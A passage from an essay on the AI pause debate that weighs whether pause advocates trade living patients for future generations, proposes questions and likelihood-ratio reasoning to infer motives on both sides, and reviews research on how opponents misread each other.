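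A sacrifice would be more telling if it came from someone who would lose a treatment because of a pause. If the woman with cancer campaigned for a pause, nobody could accuse her of leaving all the harm to other people, though she might still be acting for her grandchildren or for people living in the year 30,000.

### Violence and threats

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account bearing the suspect's name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". The posts suggest that the account's owner was interested in the book's argument, but they do not establish that the book led to the attack. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in discrediting people who want to stop its work.

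Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, WIRED reported. The group said it had expelled him and told the police it feared he might hurt people who worked on AI.

PauseAI called the attacks on Altman and his home "morally wrong". It wrote that it rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they would fail to advance its goals. A reader commenting underneath objected on practical grounds, writing that violence "will not solve the problem".

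The difference bears on swamping, because someone who always put the interests of 10²³ future people first could object to killing an executive only on the grounds that it would backfire. If PauseAI's leaders mean what they wrote, there are things they would not do to a living person even to save the future. But a calculating extremist would publish the same statement. Stop AI's warning is somewhat better evidence, because the group told the police about one of its own people and this protected its opponents, although it also protected the group from blame.

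Even if the courts find that fear of extinction drove the attack on Altman, that would not show whom the attacker hoped to save or what other supporters value, just as an attack on an abortion clinic does not show what most opponents of abortion value. Violent people can join any movement large enough to attract strangers, and the organisers' response is better evidence about the movement than the attacker's diary.

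Pause advocates accept force by governments as a last resort. PauseAI expects that economic sanctions may be enough to enforce a treaty but says that military intervention "might be necessary in extreme cases". Scher and colleagues would let countries escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to other means of disrupting a superintelligence project. They considered requiring data centres to be far from cities but decided against it, partly because they expected that governments could shut down an illegal one "without much collateral damage". They may have been too optimistic, but they had thought about the people living nearby.

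### The same checks on accelerationists

Marc Andreessen, who called slowing AI a form of murder, and his wife donated $27.5 million to Stanford Hospital's emergency department in 2007. In January 2025, his firm and the drug company Eli Lilly announced a fund of up to $500 million for biotechnology start-ups. The fund is an investment and may earn him a profit, but patients would still benefit from any successful drugs. The foundation that controls OpenAI has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for making society more resilient to AI.

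These sums are evidence against indifference to the sick, just as Moskovitz's malaria grants are. They are weaker evidence about who would receive the cures. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post about what slower AI would cost, asked why the companies that owned powerful AI would help the poor, given that many people already die of curable diseases because they can't pay for treatment. Access matters a great deal to the argument for speed. In Bostrom's now-or-never choice, the highest tolerable risk fell from 97% to 25% if only one person in a hundred received the treatments. An accelerationist who cites all 170,000 daily deaths should therefore want to pay for the treatments as well as invent them, but neither Andreessen's manifesto nor Barnett's essay is mainly about paying for them.

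Opponents of regulation also spend heavily on elections. Super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend without limit, have taken money from the AI industry and accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress. If Andreessen is right that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths, paying to defeat regulation might save more people than buying malaria nets. Critics who accept this reasoning also have to accept it as a defense of the Future of Life Institute's spending on videos.

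Few accelerationists have had to give up anything comparable to Coxon's shares. Barnett's work on automation at Mechanize is what one would expect from someone who thinks general-purpose AI will save the sick, but he also stands to profit from it. His career is therefore weaker evidence of motive than a hunger strike is. He may still be sincere, since building something quickly seldom requires the kind of sacrifice that opposing one's employer often does.

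Both sides use language that could encourage violence. If warnings that AI will kill everyone helped provoke the attack on Altman's home, telling the public that regulators are committing murder carries a similar danger. Yudkowsky and Soares write of the "mustache-twirling villainy" of people who would risk every life on Earth for their own immortality. They name no one, and they advise such people to sign up for brain preservation.

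## How to tell which description fits a given advocate

People with very different values can go on the same hunger strike or sign the same letter. Asking an advocate what would change her mind can reveal more, as long as the possible motives predict different answers. Five descriptions cover most of the motives that critics and advocates have suggested:

- Protecting the living: she counts mainly people alive today and thinks AI is likely to kill them.
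- Counting future people: she counts everyone who might ever live, and they are so numerous that they decide the matter.
- Continuation: she wants humanity or her own family to carry on, but she is not adding up future lives.
- Present harms: she wants a pause because AI is taking people's jobs, for example, or helping fraudsters.
- Loyalty: she supports a pause because her friends do, or because it earns her respect in a group she values.

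Several of these descriptions can fit one person. An illustrator might join a march because image generators have taken her work, because she fears for her daughter and because her flatmate asked her to come. To judge the accusation against her, a critic needs to know which of these reasons she could lose and still want a pause.

The list is incomplete. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit mentioned that people also want to live in a world they understand, which a pause might preserve for a while even if AI never killed anyone.

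### Questions that separate the descriptions

Advocates' answers to questions about realistic policies often don't show which of these motives they have. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a ten-year pause would halve that risk, someone who counts only the living should support the pause, and so should someone who counts 10²³ future people. They start to disagree when the risk is lower and the delay is longer.

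Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone but would otherwise cure nearly all disease as soon as it arrived, and a 30-year pause would remove the risk. At the full break-even rate, a pause that long would have to cut the risk by about 23 percentage points, and this one cuts it by only one, so anyone who counts only the living should reject it. In Bostrom's main timing tables, someone who starts from a 1% risk should never wait more than 1.7 months, however quickly safety research reduces the risk. The death rate he uses is too high, but with the actual rate his formula still gives a limit of little more than six months.

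The question has to mention the cures, because someone who expects AI to do little for medicine thinks patients would lose little by waiting. She could accept a 30-year delay even if she cared only about people alive today.

Anyone who is weighing lives and accepts the pause despite the cures must think extinction at least 23 times as bad as the deaths of everybody now alive. She could reach that conclusion by counting 10²³ future people or only 200 billion. Repeating the question with a lower risk helps to distinguish these cases. "Astronomical Waste" implies that a 30-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about three in a hundred million, so someone who follows its arithmetic would still say yes at one in a million. Someone who simply wants humanity to continue would probably decide at a much higher risk that the patients matter more. The risk at which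 an advocate changes her answer shows roughly how much weight she gives the future.

The next three questions leave her own estimate of the risk alone and change something else.

If nobody else were ever going to be born, with or without AI, an advocate who wants a pause to protect people alive today would have the same reason for it as she does now. An advocate motivated by the number of future people would lose that reason. One who wants humanity to continue would lose most of her reason for a pause, because humanity would end within about a century anyway.

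Suppose AIs that replaced humanity would live lives as good as ours. This matters a great deal to someone who counts all future lives impartially, but it gives little comfort to someone who wants human grandchildren.

Suppose researchers found a way to stop ageing and cure most diseases without AI. Far fewer people would die during a pause, so anyone who had been weighing those deaths should now be willing to wait longer. An advocate whose other concerns outweigh her concern for patients so heavily that it never affected her answer would support the same length of pause as before. This is close to a direct test of Barnett's accusation, but it works only for advocates who think the risk from AI is moderate. Someone who is almost certain that AI will kill everyone would hardly change her answer either, since she never expected AI to save the patients.

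Two more questions help identify advocates moved by present harms or by loyalty. The first is whether an advocate would still want a pause if AI could not cause extinction, as someone worried about jobs would. The second is whether she would drop the demand if her group's leaders dropped it without giving a reason, as someone moved mainly by loyalty probably would. But she may also follow her leaders because they know more than she does. It would be stronger evidence of loyalty if she followed them but ignored strangers with the same expertise.

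The table shows what each description predicts when it is the only one that applies.

| Question | Protecting the living | Counting future people | Continuation | Present harms | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-year pause to remove a 1% risk, if AI would cure nearly all disease? | No | Yes | Only if the wish is very strong | Only if the harms seem bad enough | The group's answer |
| What if nobody else will be born? | No change | Much less support | Less support | Little change | The group's answer |
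| What if AI successors would live equally good lives? | No change | Much less support | No change | No change | The group's answer |
| What if medicine cured ageing and disease without AI? | Would wait longer | No change | Would wait longer | Little change | The group's answer |
| What if AI could not cause extinction? | Drops the pause | Drops the pause | Drops the pause | Still wants a pause | The group's answer |
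| What if the group dropped its demand? | No change | No change | No change | No change | Drops the pause |

A single answer can mislead. Someone who believes it is wrong to impose even a small chance of death on others without their consent would accept the 30-year pause at 1% risk, as would someone who counts future people. But she would still accept it if nobody else were going to be born.

### How much one answer should count

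A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one description over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first description is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. A critic multiplies their starting odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a critic has ruled out every other motive and thinks an advocate is equally likely to be protecting the living or counting future people. The advocate then says, "I fear for my children." Perhaps 90% of advocates who are protecting the living would say this, but so would 80% of those who are counting future people, since they have children too. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1, so the probability that the advocate is protecting the living rises only from 50% to 53%.

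The critic then asks her about the 30-year pause at 1% risk, and she supports it. Perhaps 80% of advocates who count future people would support it, compared with 5% of those who protect the living. The ratio is now 16 to 1 in favour of counting future people. If the critic again starts from even odds, the probability that she is counting future people rises to 94%. If she had rejected the pause, the ratio would have been 95 ÷ 20, or nearly 5 to 1, in favour of protecting the living.

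The result depends on the 5%, which allows for people who misunderstand the question or are extremely cautious. If 20% of the advocates protecting the living would support the pause, perhaps because they distrust promises of cures even in a hypothetical question, the ratio falls to 4 and the probability to 80%. A yes also doesn't distinguish well between advocates who count future people and those who want humanity to continue. If half of the second group would support the pause, the ratio is only 1.6, and the critic should ask about AI successors next.

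If a campaigner says in forty speeches that she fears for her children, she probably chose the line once and kept using it, so the forty speeches are not much better evidence than one. Raising the ratio of 1.125 to the fortieth power would give odds of more than 100 to 1, but that calculation treats each speech as independent evidence.

The critic's starting odds also matter. If he had thought that only one advocate in ten was counting future people, her support for the 30-year pause would raise the probability to 64% instead of 94%.

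*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides some evidence about where those odds should start. It studied what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI in episodes released between 2018 and 2026. It used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, it found 7,526 pairs of arguments with contradictory conclusions. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values.

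The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence.

This is a reason to suspect a difference in forecasts before a difference in values. However, the guests were discussing how dangerous AI is, which calls for forecasts. A debate about how many cures to give up for safety might have revealed more conflict over values. Guests also left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinions.

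### Three advocates

Oliver Habryka has come closest to answering the question about future people. He says his support for some measures depends on counting them, though protecting the living might be enough to justify a milder slowdown. His worry about people dying before general AI arrives also suggests an answer to the question about ageing. If only the living counted, he would probably think a cure found without AI strengthened the case for delay. He did not say in that discussion whether happy AI successors would change his mind or how small a risk would justify a 30-year pause. A critic therefore cannot tell whether future people always outweigh the living in his reasoning or do so only on some questions.

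Häggström is harder to classify. His fear that AI will kill him before he is 65 is consistent with wanting to protect people alive today, but he also says that he cares about future generations, and he does not say what he would want if there were none. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, but this is a guess about other people, and he cites no survey to support it. If he feels the same way, he might support a very long pause even if the risk were only 1%, without giving any weight to future generations.

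His demand for consent is a reason that none of the five descriptions covers. If consent alone decided the matter for him, he should drop his objection after a fair vote in favour of superintelligence, even if the risk were still 20%. But he says he would ask for at least the agreement of a solid majority, so he may have other conditions. He doesn't say how long a pause should last.

Holly Elmore's statements about lost jobs and deaths she attributes to ChatGPT fit a concern with present harms, and her fear that "we were doomed to die" fits a concern with protecting the living. An advocate who privately gave weight to future people could have said the same things. The interviewer who mentioned cures for cancer came closest to asking her a question that would distinguish these motives, but she responded by doubting the companies' sincerity. She did not say how long patients should wait or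 whether she would still want a pause if AI could not cause extinction. Her statements therefore neither confirm nor refute the charge that she would sacrifice the living to the far future.

### Why advocates' answers may mislead

Campaigners choose reasons they expect to work. An advocate who cares mostly about the far future could easily follow Scott Alexander's advice and talk about "you and everyone you know". "I fear for my children" is therefore weak evidence of motive, because such an advocate is about as likely to say it as one who cares mostly about people alive today.

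Conversely, an advocate who is simply afraid of dying might talk about future generations because her audience likes that message better. In his reply to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Will MacAskill cited tests by Rethink Priorities of how educated members of the public react to different messages. One of the three most popular was about ensuring a good future for "our children's children" and the generation after them. When people said how much their government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last, though MacAskill did not think this revealed very much.

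What advocates say is more reliable when it weakens their own case. Habryka volunteered that the case for slowing AI would be much weaker if only people now alive counted, which few people would say if they were just trying to win support. It also helps to compare what advocates tell voters with what they tell colleagues.

Advocates may also give the answer that sounds decent rather than the true one. Hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that they would let the woman with cancer die for the sake of people near another star, and even fewer would say that they joined a campaign to impress their friends. It is less embarrassing to say how many percentage points of risk would justify a ten-year delay, because no number is obviously the respectable answer. But experienced advocates know what their critics suspect, and they can work out the break-even rate before they answer.

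An advocate can also be sincere but wrong about her own reasons. She may have disliked AI from the start and found the argument about extinction later. If she says she wants a pause because the risk is high, but would want the same pause at a tenth of that risk, the risk probably isn't what persuades her. Hypothetical questions are hard to answer, though. If she is asked to suppose that ageing has been cured without AI, she may not believe that will happen, and may answer as though it hasn't.

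A better test is to ask her to write down now what would change her mind, and to revisit her answer when something relevant happens. If she supports a pause because of her estimate of the risk, and new research halves that estimate, she should then accept a shorter or weaker pause.

### How opponents misread each other

Critics make mistakes too. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, studied how people in bitter disputes explain each side's behaviour. They asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans to rate the motives of either their own party or the other one. Those rating their own party thought it was moved more by love for its own members than by hatred of its opponents (average ratings of 4.47 and 3.63). Those rating the other party thought it was moved more by hatred (4.56) than by love (3.53). Democrats and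 Republicans did not differ in this pattern, according to the paper's *Supporting Information*.

The researchers found the same pattern among 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians who rated both sides' reasons for supporting violence. The Palestinians rated their own side's love only slightly higher than its hatred (3.34 and 3.29), but they thought hatred motivated the Israelis much more than love did. In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence to hatred rather than love were somewhat less willing to negotiate.

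In the last study, 331 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties, and the researchers offered some of them money for judging the other party accurately. Participants who weren't offered money rated the other party 5.27 for hatred and 3.89 for love, while those who were offered money reversed the usual pattern, with ratings of 4.35 for hatred and 4.70 for love. People apparently can form a kinder view of their opponents when they have a reason to try. The result does not prove the kinder view correct, and Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not an error.

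More than a decade later, Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, wrote that nobody had replicated the finding. They repeated the comparison with 635 American partisans and then another 641, and found a large difference both times. The difference remained when they questioned 500 people from the second group again three months later. They did not register their plans in advance. They also studied only Americans, so the Israeli and Palestinian results still lack a replication of this kind.

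Hughes and Stewart also found that people who felt more threatened by the other party took a darker view of its motives but no kinder view of their own party's. The study cannot show that feeling threatened caused the darker view. Still, each side in the dispute over a pause believes the other may get enormous numbers of people killed, so both have reason to distrust their first impressions of the other's motives.

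The usual charge against pause advocates is indifference to the sick, and nobody in this dispute accuses them of hatred. Puryear, Kubin and colleagues examined a belief closer to the charge of indifference in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*. Across eight studies, Democrats and Republicans overestimated how many of their opponents approved of obvious wrongs such as embezzlement. Learning that even one opponent condemned such wrongs made people more willing to work with the other side.

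*People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* suggests, however, that people doubt their opponents' intelligence more than their morals. Some critics of pause advocates fit that description better. Andreessen wrote that his enemies had bad ideas but were not bad people, and Amodei mostly questions the judgement of the people he calls doomers. None of these studies was about AI, and a general tendency to misread opponents cannot show that a particular accusation is false.

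### The same questions for accelerationists

An accelerationist who says "AI will save lives" reveals about as little about his motives as a pause advocate who says "I fear for my children." A doctor who has watched patients die would say that AI will save lives, and so would an investor who wants his shares to rise. An accelerationist may want to protect people alive now and think the risk is low, or he may be giving weight to future people, including artificial ones. He may want his own family to live for centuries, care most about profit or national power, or share the enthusiasm of the people he works with.

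The question about ageing is especially useful. If researchers cured ageing and most diseases without AI, an accelerationist who wanted speed for the sake of patients should be willing to wait for safer AI, while one who wanted profit or glory would be in just as much of a hurry. Barnett does not answer this question in the statements described earlier. But he hopes his work will help bring about a peaceful transfer of power to AIs, so he might still have a reason to hurry if nobody needed the cures.

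Barnett has described one delay he would accept and one he would reject. Both answers are consistent with wanting to protect the living, but the cases are easy, and a selfish investor might give the same answers because he would die in a catastrophe too. A one-year pause that cut the risk by two percentage points, instead of the ten in Barnett's example, would be a harder test. Someone who counts only the living should accept it even if Barnett's high estimate of the deaths from delay is right. Since Barnett also objects to coercion, a fair test would use a pause that every company had joined voluntarily.

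Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, without saying how much risk would make him accept a delay. Unless he says, nobody can tell whether he expects AI to be safe or would want speed even if it were dangerous. Critics could also ask him how much risk he would accept if only one person in a hundred received the cures. If his concern is for the patients, he should accept much less risk in that case than if everyone received them.

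To test whether the founder of an AI company is motivated by glory or profit, a critic could ask the founder to imagine a public laboratory launching the same system on the same day. Patients would get the same cures, but the laboratory would get the money and the fame. A founder who is hurrying for the patients' sake should be as eager for that launch as for the company's own.

Even a long paper in favour of speed may reveal little about what its author values. Bostrom planned to work out the best launch date on an impersonal view as well, but he left that part out because the paper was already so long. Häggström insists that Bostrom take responsibility for what he chose to publish now and what he postponed to a future that may never come. That is a reasonable complaint about the paper's possible effect on policy. But the omission is weak evidence of Bostrom's values, because a writer who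 cared only about the living could have published the same paper as one who ran out of room.
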